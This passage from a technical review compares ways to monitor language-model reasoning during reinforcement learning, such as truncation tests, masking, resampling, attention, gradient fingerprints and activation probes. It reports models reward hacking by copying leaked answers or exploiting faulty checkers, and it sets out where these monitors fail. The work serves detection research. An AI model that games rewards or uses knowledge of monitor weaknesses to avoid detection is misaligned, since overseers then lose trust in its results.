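If the model averaged 0.35 before training, TRACE would flag the first response but not the second. Generating five 20-token answers at each of ten cuts would take 1,000 tokens, about a quarter of the length of a trace, so scoring every rollout would add about a quarter to the batch's generation. Coding tasks would take many more tokens to score, because each forced answer is a whole program.

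Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared TRACE with larger language models that read the reasoning. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a monitor catches most hacks and most of its flags are correct. For a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to copy leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off near 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1.

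TRACE also detected the model that did real arithmetic and then added a minus sign to get past a faulty checker. The model's forced answers were already negative at early cuts, so they earned the reward long before it finished the arithmetic.

For the mathematics result, Wang, Joshi and colleagues began measuring late in training, only after the hacking model was earning more reward than a model trained without the flaw. When Wang, Pham and colleagues ran TRACE on earlier checkpoints of a similar run, its F1 score was at most 0.53. TRACE also needs some reasoning to truncate. One 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to exploit a faulty code checker without writing any reasoning, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

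Even when TRACE is right about a response, it doesn't identify the step that produced the answer.

### Masking part of the reasoning

A test can avoid generation altogether by keeping the response fixed and measuring how probable its answer is under the model. Khandoga and colleagues replace one span of the reasoning, such as "23 + 45 = 68", with filler tokens of the same length. They then compare the probability of the answer with and without the span:

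importance = ln P(answer | full reasoning) − ln P(answer | reasoning with the span masked)

If masking "17 × 4 = 68" lowers the probability of 408 from 0.9 to 0.45, the span's importance is ln 2, or about 0.69. A negative value means the answer becomes more probable without the span, which happened for 3.5% of the spans analyzed.

Their method examines at most ten spans per response, with one run through the model for each. Training still took 32–74% longer, depending on the model. For the slowest model, masking took 36 seconds per update and generation took 42. Generation was fairly quick here because grade-school problems need only short solutions. The software also processed masked copies of different lengths inefficiently, and the researchers estimate that better batching would make this processing two to three times as fast.

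Masking leaves all the later text in place, so it can't show how the model would have reasoned without the span. The answer may also appear elsewhere in the text. In the solution to one problem about a buffet, the final subtraction, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28, had the lowest importance of any span. Khandoga and colleagues say this is because the subtraction was mechanical by that point, but the solution's next sentence repeats the answer, so the model could also have copied it from there.

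The filler tokens are another problem, since they never appeared in the middle of a text during the model's original training. The evidence that the scores are informative is indirect. Giving more weight to important spans during training raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points, and reversing the weights lowered it by 0.3 to 1.8. With three runs per setting, only one of the three gains in final accuracy was statistically significant. The method brought no gain in coding, where its search for arithmetic expressions misses loops and conditions.

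### One continuation per sentence

Drawing one continuation per sentence, as Macar and colleagues did in their hiring experiment, requires generating 72 trace-lengths of text for a response of 144 sentences, instead of 7,200. A single continuation on each side of a sentence gives almost no information about that sentence's effect, because the standard error is 0.71. Averaging over similar sentences in 500 responses reduces the standard error to about 0.03. By the same formula, reliably detecting the 7.5-point effect of the reminder about interviewing would take about 700 appearances of that reminder.

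Averaging over similar sentences cannot show whether one of them mattered in a particular rollout. The method also needs many responses to the same prompt. Macar and colleagues had 500, but two training studies, one by Khandoga and colleagues and one by Parekh and Goyal, used only eight rollouts per prompt. With so few, an overseer in ordinary training would have to pool sentences across different problems, where similar wording may have different effects.

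### Counting passes through the model

Most of the proxy scores generate no text, so it makes more sense to count how many times they run a finished response through the model. A forward pass processes all the tokens in parallel and produces the activations. Generating a response is much slower because the model produces tokens one at a time. A backward pass computes gradients and takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

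The table shows how much computation each check takes for one response with 144 sentences, assuming the software reads any shared text once and keeps the intermediate results.

| Check | Forward passes | Backward passes | Extra generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model in training | 0 | 0 | None |
| Probe on a frozen copy | 1 | 0 | None |
| Attention weights between sentences | 1 | 0 | None |
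| Gradient fingerprint | 1 | 1 | None |
| Masking spans | 5–10 | 0 | None |
| Blocking attention to each sentence in turn | 144 | 0 | None |
| Learned attention mask | 200 | 200 | None |
| TRACE, ten cuts | 1 | 0 | 50 short answers |
| Forced answering at every step | 1 | 0 | 144 short answers |
| One continuation per sentence | 1 | 0 | 72 trace-lengths |
| Five steps, 20 continuations on each side | 1 | 0 | 100 trace-lengths |
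| Every step, 100 continuations | 1 | 0 | 7,200 trace-lengths |

Parekh and Goyal run each rollout through a frozen copy of the original model, so that their probe always reads activations from the same model. Scoring one coding rollout this way took about 319 milliseconds on an A100 GPU, compared with about 533 milliseconds for the forward and backward pass of a training update. The probe therefore adds about 60% to the time for the update calculation, but much less to the whole training step, which also includes generating the rollout. The frozen copy also takes about 16 gigabytes of memory for an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter.

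Attention weights take little arithmetic to compute but a lot of storage. The 14-billion-parameter model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 1,920 attention heads, which together produce about 17 billion weights over a response of 4,208 tokens. Software for fast generation normally discards these weights, so the table counts a separate pass to compute them. Averaging them for each pair of sentences during that pass leaves only about 20 million numbers to store.

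The time needed to compute a gradient fingerprint depends on how much of the model the gradient covers. Wang, Pham and colleagues add small sets of trainable parameters, called adapters, to five layers and compute gradients only for those. This took 2.8 minutes in their runtime comparison, compared with 10.2 minutes with adapters on every layer and 120 minutes for the full gradient. They describe these times as per response but elsewhere report about 10 minutes per response for the full gradient, so the ratios are more reliable than the minutes. The five-layer version was also more accurate, with F1 scores of 77–83%, compared with 69–79% for adapters on every layer.

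A score based on attention can still take a lot of compute. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) first weakens the model's attention to its own reasoning, then adjusts a mask over the attention scores until the model again gives its answer a high probability. This takes 200 optimization steps per rollout, each with a forward and a backward pass. If each step took the 533 milliseconds that Parekh and Goyal measured for an update, one rollout would take nearly two minutes and a batch of 256 would take more than seven hours on a single GPU. The steps in *AtManRL* were probably faster because it used a smaller model and responses of at most 1,024 tokens, but its experiments still ran on 48 A100 GPUs.

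### Paying once for labels

The labels used to train a probe often come from a causal test. Parekh and Goyal used forced answering to label steps before reinforcement learning began. Training the probe took about 2 GPU-hours for each kind of task, or about 3% of the 60 GPU-hours their average training run used. In a long run, scoring takes far more compute than training the probe. At 319 milliseconds per rollout, scoring five million rollouts would take about 440 GPU-hours.

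The compute needed to produce the labels depends heavily on the causal test. For 1,000 responses of 144 steps each, forced answering at every step takes at most about 2,200 trace-lengths, less than generating nine batches. Full resampling takes 7.2 million trace-lengths, more than the number of rollouts in the entire training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* describes a way to label important steps with less compute. The method first uses gradients, with one backward pass per target step, to discard steps that have little influence on the answer. It then tries removing the remaining steps one at a time, and forces the model to answer five times after each removal. A step stays out only if at least four of the five answers are correct and the shortened reasoning is still plausible under the model. A version that ranked the steps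 at random and skipped the gradient stage took significantly longer because it had to test every step. A probe trained on these labels needs only the activations from one forward pass.

Labels have to be renewed once they no longer describe the model. Wang, Pham and colleagues recluster fingerprints at each checkpoint they examine, so a reviewer has to judge another 32 examples each time. For a probe, renewing 1,000 labeled responses by forced answering would again take up to nine batches. With the reduced resampling test, at five steps per response, it would take about 390 batches.

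## Do attention and gradient scores agree with causal tests?

An overseer could compute attention weights or gradients for every rollout, because they need only one or two passes through the model. These scores can replace resampling only if they pick out the same steps as resampling does. The few direct comparisons show weak agreement for attention and mixed results for gradients, though the comparisons don't all use the same causal test.

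### Attention heads that single out sentences

Bogdan and colleagues expected later sentences to attend heavily to the important earlier ones, and expected only some of the model's 1,920 attention heads to show this clearly. To find those heads, they did the following for each head and each response:

1. Average the attention weights between every pair of sentences. This gives a table with a column for each earlier sentence and a row for each later one.
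2. Average each column, which gives the attention that one sentence receives from the rest of the response. Pairs fewer than four sentences apart don't count, since sentences attend more to their close neighbors anyway.
3. Calculate the kurtosis of these column averages, which is high when a few of them stand far above the rest.

For example, in a response of ten sentences, a head that gives five sentences the same high average attention and the other five the same low average has a kurtosis of 1. The kurtosis rises to 8.1 if only one sentence gets the high average and the other nine get the low one.

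Receiver heads are those with the highest kurtosis across responses. A sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it gets from the top 16 to 64 of them, depending on the analysis. Heads with high kurtosis on one half of the problems tended to have high kurtosis on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. The top 16 also tended to favor the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But randomly chosen heads reached 0.45, so much of that agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

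The researchers tested whether the model needs these heads by switching them off and comparing the result with switching off other heads in the same layers. The model normally solved 64% of the test problems. It solved 49% with 256 receiver heads off and 53% with 256 other heads off. With 512 heads off, it solved 28% and 37% respectively, a statistically significant difference. Receiver heads therefore matter somewhat more than others, but this doesn't show that the sentences they attend to matter more.

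### Agreement with resampling

Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to measure each sentence's effect on later sentences, then compared these effects with receiver-head scores. Because some sentences make later ones less likely, they ignored the sign of each effect and averaged the sizes. In the page-counting problem, for instance, stating the total number of 4s made a later recheck 22 percentage points less likely.

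They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across the 20 responses, all from one model, the mean correlation was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.30, and 18 responses had a positive correlation. If the two scores follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a correlation of 0.22 means that attention puts two sentences in the same order as the causal test about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

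This figure measures a sentence's effect on the rest of the reasoning, which can differ from its effect on the answer. Self-checking sentences were among those that receiver heads attended to most, but they had fairly low importance for the answer when measured by resampling. A monitor based on these heads would probably flag many checks that didn't change the answer.

A sentence's position also affects its score. Attention weights sum to one, so later in a response they are divided among more earlier sentences, which tends to reduce each sentence's share. But being late also tends to raise a sentence's score, because the sentences that follow it are all fairly close. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects invalidated their results, but their only correction was to leave out close neighbors.

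Researchers were arguing about whether attention explains a model's predictions before reasoning models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often correlated poorly with gradient scores and with the effect of removing a word, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that these results didn't rule out attention as an explanation, partly because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights without retraining the rest of the model. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues showed that a model can be trained to give certain words little attention while still relying on them.

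### How noise affects the comparison

Some of the disagreement comes from the resampling test itself, whose results vary from one set of rollouts to another. If repeating the test gives results that correlate with the first set at some value, called the reliability, then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

An observed correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.31 if the test's reliability were 0.5, and 0.44 if it were 0.25. For the true correlation to be 0.9, the reliability would have to be only 0.06, which means two runs of the test would hardly agree. Noise could therefore be reducing a moderate correlation to 0.22, but probably not a high one.

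Measuring the reliability would narrow this down. Du and colleagues did something similar when they estimated a noise ceiling for models that read the text, but the attention result has no such estimate.

Noise also inflates the reference scores, because ignoring the sign makes every random fluctuation count as a positive effect. Suppose a later sentence appears in half of all rollouts, whether or not an earlier sentence is present. With 100 rollouts that include the earlier sentence and 100 that don't, the measured effect would still average about 6 percentage points. If only ten of the resampled rollouts pass the similarity filter, that average rises to about 13 points.

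Calculations tend to leave few such rollouts, so resampling may overstate how much the calculations influence later sentences. Receiver heads attend little to calculations, so this bias would lower the measured agreement.

### Blocking attention

Bogdan and colleagues also intervened on attention, using a method called attention suppression. They blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and ran the same response through the model again. They used KL divergence to measure how far the model's prediction moved at each later token, then averaged the logarithms of these values over each later sentence.

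In the problem about the binary digits of 66666, the model decided to recheck its answer of 20 and, 31 sentences later, reported 19 instead. Blocking the sentence in which it decided to recheck strongly affected the sentence that reported 19.

Suppression agreed with resampling about as weakly as receiver heads did. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.20 (0.12 to 0.27), and the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 responses. For sentences fewer than five apart, the mean rose to 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40), enough to order about 61% of pairs correctly. This makes sense because resampling includes effects that pass through other sentences, and nearby sentences have few others between them.

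Receiver-head scores and suppression had a correlation of only 0.19. All three methods therefore agree weakly with one another, to a similar degree, though the comparisons aren't strictly alike because some rank single sentences and others rank pairs. Resampling has a low correlation with another causal test as well as with attention weights.

One reason is that the tests measure different effects. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes effects within one fixed chain of thought from effects on the range of chains the model might have written. Suppression measures the first kind of effect, and resampling measures the second. The paper's method, AttriCoT, also measures effects within a fixed chain. It deletes each step in turn, measures how the probability of every later step changes, and fits a linear model to the results.

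On grade-school mathematics, AttriCoT scored up to 15–30% higher than suppression, depending on the model. The score came from perturbing parts of a response and tracking the effect on the model's output, which is close to what AttriCoT itself does. The result suggests that deletion tests effects within a fixed text better than suppression does, but it doesn't show that deletion agrees better with resampling.

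### What a gradient estimates

A gradient can approximate the effect of deleting a step without actually deleting it. Let x be the list of numbers that represents the step at the model's input, let x₀ be whatever takes its place after deletion, and let f be the probability of the answer. The approximation is

f(x) − f(x₀) ≈ (gradient of f at x) · (x − x₀)

The dot product multiplies each difference by the slope in that direction and adds up the results. This is a first-order approximation, which treats f as a straight line between x₀ and x. It works well for small changes, but deleting a whole step is rarely small.

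A gradient score can fail badly when the model is nearly certain. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability and is almost flat at both ends. Suppose the probability that a model answers 408 is σ(10s − 2), where s is 1 if a particular step is present and 0 if it isn't.

| | Probability of 408 |
|---|---|
| Step present, σ(8) | 0.9997 |
| Step deleted, σ(−2) | 0.12 |
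| Actual effect of deletion | 0.88 |
| Effect estimated from the gradient at s = 1 | 0.003 |

The gradient underestimates the effect by a factor of about 260 because of saturation. The answer's probability is already so close to 1 that weakening the step slightly barely changes it, even though deleting the step would change it much more. Using the log probability instead gives almost the same estimate. Language models use softmax, which extends the sigmoid to many options, so their gradients flatten in the same way. The problem is likely to be worst late in a response, once the answer is stable.

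Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope at several points between s = 0 and s = 1. In the example, five evenly spaced points give an estimate of 0.89, close to the true 0.88. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

Integrated gradients can still disagree with deletion when either of two steps is enough to produce the answer. If the answer's probability is σ(10a + 10b − 2), where a and b are 1 when their step is present and 0 when it is deleted, integrated gradients gives each step a score of 0.44, half the total change in probability. Deleting only one step changes the probability by less than 0.001.

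Even an exact estimate would share the main weakness of masking, because all the later text stays in place. In the 66666 problem, a gradient can show that the decision to convert to decimal made the next few sentences more probable, but it can't show that the model would often have continued toward the wrong answer without that decision. Once a response contains "340 + 68", the plan to split 24 into 20 and 4 adds little to the probability of 408. Suppression and deletion have the same weakness when the rest of the text stays fixed.

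### Ranking steps by gradient

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* uses gradients to decide which steps to try deleting first. The researchers begin with a matrix of how much each earlier step influences each later one. For each pair, they add up the probabilities of the later step's tokens and compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the earlier step's input. The matrix entry is the length (L2 norm) of that gradient. It has no sign, so a step that makes later text less probable can score as high as one that makes it more probable.

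Starting from the last step needed for the answer, the procedure works backward and keeps the most influential earlier steps. It then tries to delete the remaining steps one by one, beginning with the least influential. As described earlier, the model must still reach the answer after each deletion, and the shortened reasoning must remain plausible. The plausibility score is

1 − (perplexity of shortened reasoning − perplexity of full reasoning) / (perplexity of bare answer − perplexity of full reasoning)

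Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. If perplexity is 1.5 for the full reasoning, 2.0 for the shortened version and 6.5 for the bare answer, the shortened version scores 1 − (2.0 − 1.5)/(6.5 − 1.5), or 0.9. It must score at least 0.8. Without this minimum, the procedure could delete everything except "The answer is 408."

The steps that survive are called the core, and a better ranking should leave a smaller core. The researchers compared the gradient ranking with a random order and with a ranking that Gemini-2.5-Pro, a large language model, made by reading the text. The table gives the average core size as a percentage of the steps needed to reach the answer, for two sets of math problems.

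| Problems and ranking | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
| HARP, language model | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| HARP, gradient | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| MATH-500, random | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500, language model | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |
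| MATH-500, gradient | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |

The gradient ranking beat the random order in nine of ten comparisons, but only by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. The language model's ranking did worse than the random order every time, by 5 to 12 points.

The exception was OLMo-3-7B on HARP, where the random order left a core of 24.1% and the gradient ranking left 26.3%. The paper nevertheless describes the gradient ranking as consistently best. One of its appendices gives the gradient ranking a core of 20.1% for the same model and problems, which would make it better than the random order. The two sets of figures differ by at most 3.6 points elsewhere, so one of the OLMo figures may be a mistake.

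The procedure checks every deletion with a causal test and keeps trying until no more succeed, so even a random order ends with a fairly small core. This makes core size a rough measure of fidelity, and the small margins don't necessarily mean that gradients carry little information. The core sizes show that gradients help decide what to test first, but not how accurate they would be without the test.

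Changing the gradient method made little difference. For the 14-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, integrated gradients with five points left a core of 26.1%, and the plain gradient left 27.8%. Multiplying the gradient by the input (as in the first-order approximation with x₀ set to zero) left 29.2%. The researchers kept the plain gradient because integrated gradients took much more compute.

### Integrated gradients and ablation

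*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. The researchers asked two models whether the person telling an anecdote was in the wrong. One version of the prompt added a remark that the user thought so. This remark lowered the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B-it from 76.2% to 72.6%, and that of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 72.3% to 62.5%. In a sample of 500 responses from each model, a keyword search found only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that mentioned the remark, though it may have missed some.

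To locate the remark's influence, they ran the same response under both prompts. They trained a small network to add a correction to the activations at each token, about halfway through the model. These corrections brought the model's predictions under one prompt closer to its predictions under the other. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each correction contributed. For the causal test, they removed (ablated) one correction at a time and reran the remaining layers.

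| | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and ablation | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the correction and ablation | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Another gradient method (RelP) and ablation | 0.18 | 0.16 |

These are median Spearman correlations across responses. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, integrated gradients would put about 70% of pairs in the right order for Gemma and 75% for DeepSeek. Some of this agreement didn't depend on gradients, because larger corrections tended to have larger effects, especially in DeepSeek. RelP, which uses different rules to pass gradients back through the model, scored low, so the choice of method can matter a lot.

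The correlations probably overstate how well integrated gradients would rank all the tokens in a response. Im and colleagues tested ten corrections per response, the five with the largest estimates and five chosen at random, and including the largest makes the ranking easier. When they tested every token in a few responses, the correlation was lower, which they attribute to noise among the many tokens with small estimates.

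The ablation also kept the text fixed and removed artificial corrections instead of reasoning steps. This made the causal test closer to what the score measures, which partly explains why the correlations are higher than those for attention.

The largest estimates often fell on indentation, line breaks and the wording of the question. The researchers checked this in the original model, without the added network, by swapping in activations from the other prompt at these positions. The swap closed 16% of the gap between the two sets of predictions for Gemma and 19% for DeepSeek, much more than swapping the same number of random positions did. Scoring only the sentences that appear meaningful could therefore miss part of a hint's influence.

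### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues use gradients differently. They don't estimate what would happen without a step, but look for patterns that distinguish reward hacks from honest solutions. Their method turns each rollout into a fingerprint:

1. Compare each layer's activations with those of the layer before, and select the five layers where they differ most.
2. Add adapters to those layers, and compute the gradient of the response's improbability with respect to the adapters only.
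3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers and roughly preserves the angles between gradients. Rescale the result to length 1.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centers and adjusts the centers until they settle.
5. Have a reviewer read the 16 rollouts closest to each center and decide which cluster contains the hacks.

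The reviewer in the experiments was GPT-5.3, which did not know what flaw the model might be exploiting. Each rollout then gets a score based on d_hack and d_clean, its squared distances from the two centers:

score = e^(−d_hack) / ( e^(−d_hack) + e^(−d_clean) )

A rollout with d_hack = 0.5 and d_clean = 0.9 scores 0.60, so it is somewhat more likely to be a hack. The paper's introduction says that higher scores mean honest behavior, but its formula gives higher scores to hacks.

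Tokens that the model predicts with near certainty contribute little to the gradient, so a fingerprint mostly reflects the less predictable parts of a response. Rescaling removes any information in the fingerprint's overall size. Hacks and honest solutions in mathematics also had similar lengths, which suggests that the method isn't just detecting answer length.

### How well fingerprints detect hacks

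For mathematics and coding, the labels came from the input-swap test, so the F1 score measures how well the fingerprints agree with a causal test. The table shows the mathematics results for the fingerprints and for three simpler methods that use activations or the text.

| Training updates | Gradient fingerprints | Clustering activations | Clustering text | Linear classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
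| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

In coding, fingerprints scored about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for a language model reading the reasoning. On logic questions, the scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, but the labels there came from GPT-5's judgment of the reasoning.

By update 20, 92% of rollouts were hacks. K-means tends to form clusters of similar size, so it split the hacks between the two.

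The F1 of 0.16 also suggests that the paper calculated F1 for honest solutions, not hacks. If 92% of rollouts are hacks, splitting them at random into two equal groups would give an F1 of about 0.65 for finding hacks and 0.14 for finding honest solutions. If so, the fingerprints were hardly better than chance by then.

The clusters were far from pure even earlier. At update 10 in mathematics, 82% of the rollouts in the "honest" cluster passed the swap test, but so did 34% of those in the "hacking" cluster. In coding, only 55–59% of the "honest" cluster passed. GPT-5.3 had judged 94–100% of the examples it saw from that cluster to be honest, so it identified the better cluster but greatly overestimated the share of honest rollouts in it.

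Two clusters may also be too few. On the logic questions, the fingerprints formed roughly two groups at update 10 but three by update 25, and the F1 score fell slightly.

### Using fingerprints to filter training data

Wang, Pham and colleagues also tested whether fingerprints could help a model recover. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking had taken over, sampled new responses from the model and kept those with correct answers. They then screened out suspected hacks and trained the model to imitate the remaining responses.

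| Accuracy on the intended task (%) | Mathematics | Coding | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at the stopping point | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Trained on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Filtered with TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Filtered with fingerprints | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning continued, flaw present | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without the flaw | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

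Fingerprints gave the best result among the filters on all three tasks. Their lead over TRACE was about nine of 440 test problems in mathematics and about seven of 230 in logic, which could easily be chance. The lead in coding was larger, at about 21 of 271. In mathematics, 88% of the responses that fingerprints kept passed the swap test, compared with 71% for TRACE.

Filtering with fingerprints also gave only a partial recovery, closing 37% of the gap in mathematics and 22% in coding between the model at the stopping point and the model trained without the flaw. The filtered models still did better when the prompt leaked the answer, though this advantage fell from 11.5 to 8.6 percentage points in mathematics and from 29.9 to 9.5 in coding.

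The researchers applied the filter only once, after reinforcement learning had stopped, so the model could not adapt to it. The model might adapt if they used fingerprints to screen the rollouts at every update.

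## What can a probe read from activations, and where does it fail?

Attention and gradient scores use fixed formulas, which may not match what a causal test measures. A probe learns its formula from labeled examples, so researchers can train it to predict the result of a particular causal test. How well this works depends on the labels as much as on the activations.

### From activations to a score

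Let x_j be the list of activations at token j in one layer, and let n be the number of tokens. A linear probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b. If it averages over all tokens, its score is

score = b + (1/n) × sum over tokens j of (w · x_j)

The sigmoid function turns this score into a probability, and a positive score means the property is more likely present than absent. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

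An attention probe also learns which tokens to concentrate on. One list of weights, q, determines how much each token counts, and another, v, determines what it contributes:

score = b + [sum over j of exp(q · x_j) × (v · x_j)] / [sum over j of exp(q · x_j)]

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their attention probes first pass the activations through a small neural network, then add up several such scores, each with its own q and v. Their best probes classified requests about as accurately as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

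How a probe combines tokens matters most when few tokens carry evidence. Suppose only one token in a response reveals a reward hack. That token contributes +5 and every other token contributes −1. In the attention probe, q · x is 6 for that token and 0 for the rest, and b is 0.

| Length of response | Average over tokens | Attention probe | Highest single token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.94 | +3.82 | +5 |
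| 10,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.77 | +5 |

The average misses the hack at both lengths. The attention probe detects it in the short response but not in the long one, where thousands of small weights together outweigh the single large weight. Kramár and colleagues had trouble with long inputs in practice, including too many false alarms from attention probes. One of their solutions was to use the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average.

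On the multiple-choice questions that Boppana and colleagues studied, single-token linear probes reached at most 31.85% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Their best attention probe reached 87.98%, averaged over every position in the reasoning. They trained it on responses cut off at random points so it would work at any length.

### Collecting causal labels once

A probe needs causal labels only for its training examples. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) applies this idea to resampling by training a forecaster to estimate resampling statistics from a single response.

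Researchers can save more compute by using causal labels only for testing. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model was about to stop reasoning. They labeled each of 58 test examples by sampling 50 continuations, or 2,900 in total. They labeled the 46,160 training examples by the distance to the end of the reasoning in the original response. Resampling for those too would have taken about 2.3 million continuations.

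Errors in the labels carry over to the probe, whatever the source of the labels. Random errors in the test labels make a probe look less accurate than it is. If 10% of the labels in a balanced test set are wrong at random, a perfect probe will score 90%, and a probe that scores 80% is really about 87.5% accurate.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because the probe can learn them. For example, the input-swap test can mislabel honest successes as hacks when the model solves a problem only some of the time. This happens mostly on hard problems, so a probe trained on these labels will learn to associate difficulty with hacking, and a test set with the same errors will overstate the probe's accuracy. Similarly, a probe trained on forced-answering labels would learn to overlook plans, such as the decision to convert 66666 to decimal.

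### Finding important steps

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* trains probes to predict which steps its deletion procedure will keep. The researchers labeled a step removable if the gradient stage discarded it and important if it survived every attempt at deletion. They left the steps in between unlabeled to get cleaner examples. These made up 40–53% of the steps they analyzed, depending on the model and problem set.

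The probe is a small neural network. Its input for each step is the activations from every layer, averaged over the step's tokens. Later steps don't affect this input, because activations depend only on the text so far. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent on equal numbers of important and removable steps, so guessing would score 50%.

| Problems and probe | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | OLMo-3-7B |
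|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, full context | 80.0 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| HARP, step on its own | 68.9 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 72.7 | 70.5 |
| HARP, labels from random deletion | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.4 | 79.6 | 80.9 |
| MATH-500, full context | 83.8 | 80.5 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 82.8 |
| MATH-500, step on its own | 75.6 | 57.6 | 60.3 | 61.5 | 72.3 |
| MATH-500, labels from random deletion | 80.1 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 74.9 | 77.1 |

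The probe's accuracy fell when the model read a step without the problem or the earlier reasoning. The paper reports a loss of 10–20 percentage points, although the figures in its table range from 8 to 25. Much of what the probe detects is therefore the step's relation to what came before rather than its wording.

Gemini-2.5-Pro, which judged the same kind of steps by reading the text, was at most 60% accurate, even when given the whole chain of thought. But Gemini had only instructions, while the probe was trained on thousands of labeled examples. ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the same labels, is a fairer comparison, and it also did worse than the probe. This suggests that the activations hold information that is hard to get from the text. Du and colleagues' trained critics had similar trouble with text alone.

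The reported accuracy is probably somewhat higher than the probe would reach in use. The researchers trained the probe for 30 passes through the data and used the same evaluation steps to choose the best pass and to report its accuracy. They also describe dividing the data by step, which could put steps from one response in both the training and evaluation sets.

The equal class sizes also hide how many of the probe's flags would be false alarms if important steps were rare. Suppose only 1.8% of steps were important, the same share that were consequential in one of Du and colleagues' test sets, and the probe were 80% accurate on both important and unimportant steps. In 1,000 steps, it would find 14 of the 18 important ones and raise 196 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Those flags could still help an overseer choose which steps to resample, but they wouldn't replace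 the resampling.

### Is the probe only predicting gradients?

The labels depend partly on gradients from the same model that supplies the activations. A probe might therefore learn to predict the gradient score, which would be weak evidence of whether a step can be deleted.

The researchers checked this by training new probes on labels from the random deletion order, which uses no gradients. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original on HARP and fell by 2 to 6 points on MATH-500. Most of the signal therefore doesn't come from the gradient ranking.

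They also trained probes on randomly assigned labels, and these probes reached 50% accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because no probe can predict random labels on steps it hasn't seen. The result mainly rules out mistakes such as the labels leaking into the input.

Neither control tests the deletion procedure. Both sets of labels depend on whether the model can still be made to give the right answer after a deletion, so the probes could miss whatever that test misses. Nobody has shown that these probes also predict counterfactual importance under resampling.

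### Moving a probe to another model

The paper reports that importance carries over between models, but this is true only in the sense that different models hold similar information about which steps matter. The researchers ran one model's reasoning through a second model and trained a new probe on the second model's activations. This probe predicted the first model's labels about as well as a probe on the first model did.

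Existing probes transferred much less well. The researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, then applied the second model's probe to the mapped activations. The probes were 77–83% accurate on their own models, but accuracy fell to 65–70% between DeepSeek models and 50–67% between model families. The map may have lost some of the information, but the result still means that a probe usually needs new training, and often new labels, when its model changes substantially.

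### Answers that are readable early

Boppana and colleagues used probes to look for "performative" reasoning, which continues after a model has settled on its answer, in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Their easier question set, MMLU-Redux, mostly tests recall, while the harder one, GPQA-Diamond, contains graduate-level science problems that take several steps.

One study compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through a response: an attention probe, forced answering, and a language model that read the text so far. The language model could decline to name an answer if the text didn't yet indicate one.

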